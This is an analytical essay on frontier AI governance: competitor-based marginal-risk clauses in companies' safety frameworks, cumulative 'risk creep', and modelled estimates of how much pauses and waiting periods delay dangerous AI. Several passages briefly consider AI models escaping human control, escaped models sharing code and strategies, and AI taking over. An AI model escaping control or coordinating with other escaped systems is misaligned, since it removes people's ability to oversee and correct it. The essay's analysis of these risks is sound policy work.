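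Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High biological or chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for novel weapons and, in a footnote, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. If the comparison date moved forward every year instead of staying fixed, a model that gave novices a great deal of help could fall below the threshold just because last year's models gave nearly as much.

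So both companies use a fixed date to decide whether a model is dangerous. They consider competitors' models afterwards, when they decide how strong their safeguards need to be.

### Six companies' clauses

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, examined AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will assess and limit the most serious risks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and the researchers found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

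| Company | How other companies' models come in (October 2025) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
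| Meta | Puts a model over its critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Counting Amazon is a little generous, because its only example of an existing tool is internet search. Meta's test has the strictest wording, and it could fail badly if two companies released equally dangerous models. Either model alone could then enable the catastrophe, so neither would be critical under the test, even though the catastrophe could not happen without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

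The clauses have become broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework and added one in April 2025.

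Only these two companies gave reasons. Anthropic wrote that in such a case it would add little to the risk. OpenAI wrote that a competitor's unguarded model would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. Neither mentioned commercial pressure, but Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards take time and money, and that matching competitors' weaker safeguards saves both. They add that strong safeguards can also benefit a company, since a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, and the company may find it easier to comply with later laws.

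Competitors are an unusual baseline for judging risk. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people. The brief's nearest parallel is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. That makes some sense, because preventing theft does little to reduce risk if anyone can download an equally capable model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

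### What a company has to establish first

A company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to show that the other model has passed the capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, none of the frameworks explains how the company would show this.

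Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not settled whether the model needed stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. A company assessing a competitor's model may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates what that model can do, it may drop its own safeguards without good reason.

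Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A competitor may keep some secret, and others, such as checks made before release, don't show in the model's behaviour. Different techniques may also work equally well. A company that already wants to lower its safeguards may tend to underrate its competitor's. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right on each of the three points, it would be right on all three only about half the time. Companies could improve their chances by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

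Even a company that knew everything about its competitor would have to show that the total risk would stay the same. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and each receives 100 attempts at misuse a year. Two of them block 90 attempts each and the third blocks 50, so 70 succeed. If the two careful companies weaken their safeguards until each blocks only 51, 148 succeed, more than twice as many. But if everyone who wants to misuse a model knows about the third company and can easily switch to it, all 300 attempts go there and 150 succeed, whether or not the other two weaken their safeguards.

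The argument for lowering safeguards against misuse therefore needs the second situation, and Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it:

- People with bad intentions know about the competitor's riskier model. They consider this questionable, since such people may simply use the best-known model.
- Switching costs little. This is probably true in most cases, but running a downloaded model takes equipment and skill that a website does not.
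- Using two risky models together brings no extra benefit. They think this unlikely, and cite research from 2024 on how people can combine models that are each safe on their own to do harm.

Accidents don't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose bad medical advice from a poorly guarded model seriously harms one user in a million each year. A competitor with 10 million users then causes ten cases a year, and a company with 100 million users that copies the competitor's safeguards causes 100 more. The company can't argue that this harm would have happened anyway, because its users were not using the competitor's model.

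The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If two such models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to stop than any one of them.

### Twenty small increases

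A company may be right that each of its releases adds very little risk and still contribute to a large increase in risk overall. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Suppose each release raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, and companies consider an increase of that size acceptable. After n releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its original level.

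| Releases | Risk compared with the start | Latest release adds, by the latest baseline | Latest release adds, as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 5% | 12.6% |

After twenty releases the risk is 2.65 times its original level, although nobody approved a release that increased it by more than 5 per cent. Each 5 per cent applies to a larger risk than the last, so the twentieth release adds two and a half times as much risk as the first, and the total is higher than the doubling you would get by adding up the twenty increases. The same rule would have forbidden a single release that increased the risk by 165 per cent.

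The risk from real releases doesn't necessarily compound like this. If a twentieth model is no more capable than the nineteenth and has safeguards at least as strong, it may add hardly any risk, and better defences elsewhere can reduce the total risk. But the companies are trying to make each model more capable than the last. Small increases in risk are also the hardest to measure. If a test can't distinguish a 5 per cent increase from none, each company may honestly report that its model adds no detectable risk.

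Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. They add that standards can also fall faster. If every company is allowed to lower its safeguards to the level of its weakest competitor's, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them, and a single defection can lead the rest to lower their safeguards at once.

### The clauses in late 2026

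Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the GovAI brief appeared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This was a limit on absolute risk, and the competitor clause was an exception to it. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the limit, and version 3.4, in force since July, keeps the new approach.

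Anthropic now promises a few things whatever its competitors do, such as keeping up its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends the more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

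Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change reversed Anthropic's starting point for future safeguards. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody can tell what competitors are doing, because the old policy would then have kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one doesn't require the company to adopt them. Such doubt may be common, since it is hard to establish how well another company guards its models.

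An appendix on competitors lists three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
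| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. It says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises don't cover, but that leaves it free to decide.

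The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, and it promises to admit when that risk is significant even if its own addition is small. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small addition, it must also publish:

- what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards;
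- how the comparison affected its decision;
- the benefits, if any, of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When this argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Ordinarily, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have to approve it.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to view it more positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause. If it had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that the company openly admit it may go ahead despite a high total risk. But the company still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress, and other developers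 might copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Anthropic also still has an incentive to call its marginal risk small, since it can use that argument to justify going ahead, though it must now make the argument in public and defend it to the board and the trust.

OpenAI's current clause dates from April 2025. The company may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last requirement is easy to meet. In the example of the three companies, the two that went from blocking 90 attempts to blocking 51 were still more protective than the third, even though successful misuse more than doubled. The clause therefore limits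 risk almost entirely through its condition on overall risk, which is the hardest one to check.

Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's weakly guarded model can therefore influence a release even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. The clause doesn't help a company that reaches a new level of capability first, because no competitor has reached that level.

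OpenAI intends to revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that OpenAI had slowed some of its training after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model had reached Critical capability in cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed the rating, still under the existing framework. OpenAI slowed down because of its own models' capabilities and the state of its own safeguards, so it does sometimes act on absolute risk. The August announcement doesn't say whether the revised framework will keep the clause on competitors.

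### Should anyone accept the argument at all?

An essay on the forum LessWrong rejects marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make its own conduct acceptable.

Marginal reasoning, done properly, leads to the same conclusion. One such laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4 per cent chance, so the second adds 10 percentage points. Somebody else's carelessness reduces the risk a person adds only to the extent that the same harm would have happened anyway. A company that cites its competitors' weak safeguards in its defence therefore has to show that its own safeguards would have prevented nothing.

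But the critic's moral objection applies even when the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the legal parallel of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that protecting him there would have made no difference, because the other four owners didn't protect him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. They would be judging whether each owner met a duty, and an owner can fail in a duty even when his precautions would have had no marginal effect.

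The essay also describes two practical problems with rules that limit each addition of risk. First, a company can get around such a rule by making smaller releases more often. Two releases that each add 2 per cent can pass a test that a single release adding 4 per cent would fail. Second, the additions of several companies accumulate. A company that raises the risk by 1 per cent a month raises it by 13 per cent in a year, and if ten companies do so, the risk more than triples in that time. To prevent both problems, a limit would have to cover the total that all the companies add in a year.

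The critic first argued that with three to ten leading developers, the risk each one adds could be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That reduction would hardly make an unacceptable chance of extinction acceptable. A commenter replied with the three-developer model, in which the last developer adds much less than an equal share, and the critic accepted the correction. The critic added that the companies' risks are correlated because the companies use similar technology. Both points lower the marginal risk without making the total risk more acceptable.

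Another reply was that people in AI companies don't defend their work by saying it adds little harm, because they believe they are improving the odds of a good outcome. The critic answered that the objection was to the use of marginal risk in policy, not to anyone's personal reasons. The strongest defence of the companies' clauses, which Williams and colleagues themselves find intuitively reasonable, is that a safeguard may be expensive and prevent almost nothing if an equally capable model is available without it. The same money might do more good in safety research, but a company that rejected marginal reasoning altogether would have to pay for the safeguard anyway. This defence depends on the company spending the savings on something useful, which none of the clauses requires.

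### Repairs

One remedy for risk creep is to compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest models. In the example of the twenty releases, a rule that risk may not exceed one and a half times its original level would allow eight releases and stop the ninth. The company or regulator would have to choose the date, keep the old comparison usable, and add up the effects of all the releases since then. The comparison gets harder with time because researchers who want to compare a model with the tools of 2021 need volunteers who can do without later AI, and most search engines and software now have AI built in.

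A fixed baseline can also be unfair to companies that release their models later. The ninth release might come from a careful company and add less risk than any of the other eight, yet stopping it would leave the others in use. The Frontier Model Forum worries that fixed standards could hold back companies that keep to them while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A regulator could avoid this by making all the companies strengthen their safeguards, including those on models already released, when the total risk gets too high.

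A limit on total risk would address the real concern, but it would require an estimate of absolute risk. Nuclear engineers can start from records of how often components fail, while AI developers rely mostly on expert judgement, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. If a government allowed the industry a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and divided it equally among ten companies, each company's share would be one in 100,000, which is far too small to check by experience. The government would also have to decide whether a new company gets a share and which companies' shares to reduce to provide it. A more practical approach would be to use the limit to decide which capabilities require which safeguards, and then test models for those capabilities.

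The third possibility is a set of limits that all the companies share. In the example with 300 attempts at misuse, suppose that all three companies currently block half of the attempts on their models and that anyone can switch between them. If one company improves its safeguards until it blocks 90 per cent, people switch to the other two and 150 attempts still succeed. The same happens if two companies improve. If all three do, only 30 succeed. Each company would be correct that improving alone achieves nothing, although together they would prevent 120 cases of misuse.

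Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want something like this. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It adds that security would be less demanding under such a regime because developers would not have to guard against each other stealing their models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and incident reporting. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities.

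Shared limits would need tests that give the same result whoever runs them, inspectors with access to unreleased models and safeguards, and some way to include developers in other countries. Otherwise, the careless competitor would be a company outside the agreement. The limits would also need a way to begin. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety applies once it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can already make a strong case. If every company made the same promise and waited for that evidence, none would have to go first. A common starting date, with inspections before and after it, would remove the need for any company to go first.

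## How much does a pause buy?

People use "pause" both for a company starting a training run a few weeks late and for a treaty that would stop AI development for ten years. The value of either depends on how much it delays dangerous capabilities and how much safer each month of delay makes the world. Holding a company up for weeks may hardly delay dangerous AI, and a long delay does little good if nobody uses the time well.

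### Six weeks, 14 days, and 60 to 90 days

Amodei's essay of November 2026 contained three such measures. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. For the whole industry, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

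The waiting periods should slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Within two days, forecasters had estimated by how much. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

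| Wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock's two results are enough to distinguish the marginal effect from the average. Waiting 14 days adds 37 days of delay, or 2.6 per day of waiting. Extending the wait from 14 days to 60 adds another 89 days of delay, or 1.9 per extra day, and the average over all 60 is 2.1. Multiplying the rate for the first 14 days by 60 would give 159 days of delay, about a month too many.

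So returns diminish, but slowly, probably because a longer wait slows progress and so narrows the gap between the best model researchers are allowed to use and the one they aren't. Lifland's figures also suggest diminishing returns. If his 3.5 months belong to the 60-day wait and his 5 months to the 90-day wait, the first 14 days gain 2 days each, the next 46 gain 1.7 and the last 30 gain 1.5, although he rounds too much for the last difference to mean much.

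The "only" in Gould and Bostock's title is fair as a comment on the total delay of 126 days, because Amodei hoped for far more, but it would be a poor argument against a longer wait. The sixtieth day of waiting still adds nearly two days of delay, so anyone who thinks the first 60 days worthwhile should probably want more of them, unless the downsides of each extra day grow. At 1.9 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months after every model, and a two-year delay would take about a year. The true waits would be somewhat longer, because each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, had already considered a rule of similar length, which would allow only models at least nine months old to assist AI research.

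When the wait begins also matters. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period but would start it only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. If a company normally kept a new model to itself for two months before release, Patel's version would turn a 60-day wait into a 120-day one.

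### Why one late training run buys so little

In Lifland's model, the six-week pause causes about a tenth as much delay as the 14-day wait, even though it is three times as long. One reason is that Anthropic delays only one training run, while the 14-day wait applies to every new model. The other is that research continues during the six weeks. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November, so the resulting model is better than the one they would have started in November, and this makes up for most of the lost time.

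A wait slows research itself, because researchers have to spend the 14 days using the previous model, which helps them less. If each new model makes research 50% faster, 14 days with the old model produce as much as 9.3 days with the new one, so the company loses 4.7 days per wait, or 28 days over six models. If each model doubles the speed of research, it loses 7 days per wait, or 42 in all. These speedups are invented, but the resulting totals bracket Gould and Bostock's 37 days and show why a wait causes a longer delay once AI does more of the work.

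The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control, and that all progress would stop during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. The modelled delay is less than half as long because researchers would keep working during the waits. Häggström meant 84 days to be generous and still found it absurdly small.

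His sum also shows that the 14-day wait applies to each model, so the company waits longer than that in total. Over six models, it waits 84 days to gain 28 to 37, or a third to under half a day per day of waiting. The late training run gains about a twentieth of a day per day. The repeated wait is therefore several times as effective. Dividing its gain by 14 and the late run's gain by 42 makes it look 30 or 40 times as effective.

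The six-week delay may be worth more than its 2 or 3 days suggest, because Anthropic wanted the time to make its computers hard to break into. If that work takes six weeks, finishing it before the new model exists protects the model from its first day, even if the delay barely changes the date of superintelligence. This depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case it has delayed nothing. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

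All of the modelled delays are very uncertain. Lifland calls his numbers medians of wide distributions. He also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Gould and Bostock roughly agree with Lifland, but they used the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent support.

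The model has critics. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it will outdo top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that going from the first of these to the second may depend on data from outside AI research, which automated researchers can't produce by working faster. If so, a rule that slows only AI research would delay expert-beating AI by less than the model predicts. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI learns more slowly to judge whether a good test result has any real value. Changing that assumption moves the arrival of expert-beating AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay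 of 20 months, which is about five times the delay from the 60-day wait.

### What a year of delay is worth

Nobody has measured how fast a pause would lower the risk, so these figures are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent without a pause and halves with every five years of pause. Suppose also that each year of delay does as much harm as 2 percentage points of risk, for instance because people die of diseases that AI would have cured.

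| Years of pause | Remaining risk | Last year removes | Average per year | Net gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8% | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 20.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 15.2% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 5.0% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.4 | 1.9 | −2.5 |

The pause should end when another year would remove less than 2 points. The eighth year removes just under 2, so the best length is about seven years. A government that used the average instead would pause for far too long, because the average stays above 2 points until the eighteenth year.

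The average is a good guide for a government that must accept or reject a ten-year treaty as a whole. The treaty removes an average of 3.0 points a year and loses 2, so its net gain over ten years is 10 points, even though the last three years together have a net loss of nearly one point. A government that rejected the treaty because the tenth year removes only 1.5 points would forgo the 10-point gain.

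The same curve can turn the forecasters' delays into reductions in risk.

| Measure | Delay | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| One training run six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.03–0.05 points |
| 14-day wait after every model | 37 days | 0.6 |
| 60-day wait after every model | 126 days | 1.9 |
| A real delay of one or two years | 1–2 years | 5.2–9.7 |
| A real delay of ten years | 10 years | 30 |

The late training run in the top row leaves research going, while a ten-year halt would stop it and, on this curve, remove several hundred times as much risk. The small effect of the late run is therefore not evidence that pausing AI does almost nothing. It is the opposite mistake to defend a 60-day wait by describing what safety researchers could do with one or two extra years, which overstates the benefit of the wait by a factor of three to five.

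The benefit of a pause also depends on what else people are doing about safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without any delay, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. Gan also tested rules that slow capability research by taking computing power from it as well, and the best of these lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

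In Gan's model, delay adds little to safety once safety research has plenty of computing power. One reason is that delay gives researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but also exposes the world to the risks at each level for longer. The result is a good argument for funding safety work before pursuing a short delay. It can't settle whether a ten-year pause is worthwhile, because the regulator in the model limits how long any capability may be delayed.

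### When the others keep going

A company that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous system only until a rival builds one. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for a year, each of the first 60 days of its pause delays that system by a day, and the other 305 add no delay. The average is about a sixth of a day of delay per day of pause, but no single day has that effect. If every company stops for the year, each of the 365 days adds a day of delay. Likewise, if Anthropic alone observes its waiting period, the 37 days are the maximum delay, reached only if Anthropic stays at least 37 days ahead.

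Losing the lead can also do harm. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI first and 60 per cent if somebody else does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance would then fall by 20 percentage points, so stopping would be worth it only if it could persuade the others to stop too. If a joint pause raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, Anthropic's stop would need at least a 57 per cent chance of bringing one about.

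Some people want Anthropic to take that gamble, a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence. Häggström, who also supports it, thinks the odds don't matter because anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever competitors do. But the commenter's calculation is about a complete stop. A company could reject SURA and still keep a 14-day wait, which would give up much less of its lead.

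Countries face a similar problem. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Suppose it is nine months and the United States stops completely. If Chinese developers kept their current speed, they would catch up after nine months, and extending the American pause beyond that would add no further delay. But Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers would slow down too, since they would have less capable American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If that slowed them by a third, catching up would take thirteen and a half months.

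Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, more computing power increasingly means faster progress. On this view, a country with that advantage can slow down for a while, then speed up again and stay ahead. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls on chips breaking down.

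### A pause now or a pause later

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) explains why he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. On his account, the marginal value of a month of delay has risen steeply, so the average value of past research time would be a bad guide to the value of the next month. A pause in 2023 could still have been useful, because governments could have used it to write laws.

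The same reasoning may favour waiting even longer. If the public will tolerate only one year-long pause, the pause should come when a month of research reduces risk most. Suppose a month of research now removes 0.4 points of risk, and a month with the much stronger models of the near future would remove 1. A year's pause would then remove 4.8 points now or 12 later. Pausing now is still better if the later pause has less than a 40 per cent chance of happening.

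People who want to pause now tend to doubt that there will be a chance to pause later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a government that takes a year to pass a law can't plan on pausing just before the danger. Progress may also be so fast by then that a pause declared one month late would come after the danger it was meant to prevent.

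Waiting periods partly avoid the choice between pausing now and pausing later, because they apply to both today's models and later ones, and they cause the most delay when AI is doing most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine them with a cap on research computing, which would slow progress immediately.

### Setting up and catching up

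Many kinds of pause need preparation before they do any good, because inspectors have to gain access and researchers have to change projects. If this takes the first three months in the halving example, a three-month pause removes no risk and does half a point of harm. A six-month pause removes 1.4 points of risk instead of 2.7 and does 1 point of harm, so its net benefit is only 0.4 points. A seven-year pause loses only about half a point of its benefit. A government that tried a three-month pause and found no benefit might give up the idea, although a fourth month would have removed nearly half a point of risk.

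Tests of a new model have minimum lengths too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a company from using a new version of a model internally, except for safety tests, until a set number of days after it files a fingerprint of that version with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. One reason for the increase is that some faults show up only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on long tasks or has a memory. Ten days of tests might find none of these faults and 90 might find most of them, in which case the later days would find more of them per day than the first ten.

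The proposal lets training continue during the wait because halting it would create what annawang calls an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the halt and could use them all at once when training resumed. Chips may accumulate in the same way.

Suppose all companies stop training for 12 months, then work fast enough to make up eight of them. Dangerous capabilities arrive four months late. Safety researchers gain 12 months with today's models but lose eight with the stronger models that follow. If a month of research removes 0.4 points of risk with today's models and 0.6 with the stronger ones, the gain and the loss are both 4.8 points, so the pause delays the danger without reducing it. If the pause also limited research and new chips, companies would make up less of the lost time, but the pause would be harder to enforce.

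### How long, and on whose assumptions?

In his September essay, Amodei says he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He may be right, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his measures, as they stand, would not produce a delay that long. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days in his November essay is only a starting point, and he proposes other measures too, which partly answers the objection. But a reader who combines the benefit described in September with the waiting period proposed in November will attribute the benefits of a much longer delay to one of about four months.

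Lifland calls for many years of slowdown because he doubts that people are just a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. As the halving example shows, whether slower safety research calls for a longer pause depends on the downsides of each year of pausing.

| Time for the risk to halve | First year removes | Best length if a year costs 2 points | Best length if a year costs 0.5 points |
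|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.0 points | 4 years | 6 years |
| 5 years | 5.2 | 7 years | 17 years |
| 10 years | 2.7 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 20 years | 1.4 | no pause | 29 years |

When each year of waiting does 2 points of harm, the best pause gets longer and then shorter as research slows, because very slow research doesn't do enough good to make up for the wait. Slower research keeps lengthening the best pause only when waiting does little harm. Amodei and Lifland disagree openly about how fast alignment research can go, but their views on how bad a year without more powerful AI would be matter at least as much.

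Nobody knows which row is correct, which is a reason to try pausing for a year to see how quickly the risk falls. If the risk halves in one year, the net benefit of that year is 18 points. If halving takes 20 years, the net loss is 0.6 points. If these are the only two possibilities, a trial year is worthwhile on average when the chance of the faster one is above about one in 30. Christiano's pause, which would last until alignment and security are good enough, would allow this kind of learning, though a pause without an end date may be harder to agree on.

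Lifland also values a short pause because it might lead to an international slowdown. He would use the early pause to try hard for one and, if that failed because China was determined to race, would have AI development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly think the year they hope to gain from a cap on research computing is most likely not enough, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

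A short pause can be credited with some of the value of a long one if it makes the long one more likely, but only in proportion to the change in probability. On the original curve, a one-year pause removes 5.2 points and a ten-year pause removes 30, which is 24.8 more. If the one-year pause also raises the chance of a ten-year pause from 10 to 20 per cent, it should be credited with a tenth of those 24.8 points, or about 2.5. Crediting it with all 30 would be wrong.

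The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives more weight to what people lose by waiting. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die. The paper counts only the interests of existing people. In one simple calculation, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it went well, so building it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

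That calculation compares the total effects of building superintelligence with those of never building it, so it can't show that people should build it this year instead of next. Bostrom treats timing separately, using models that include progress in safety, a preference for earlier benefits, and the better quality of life that superintelligence might bring. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

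His starting point doesn't always imply a short pause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved them all, each year of delay loses that 0.75 per cent, and the best pause in the original halving example would last 14 years. The best pause is shorter if people discount later benefits, or if safety research goes much faster once the finished system is there to study. It is longer if one also counts the people who would never be born after a catastrophe, because the deaths during a delay then matter much less by comparison.

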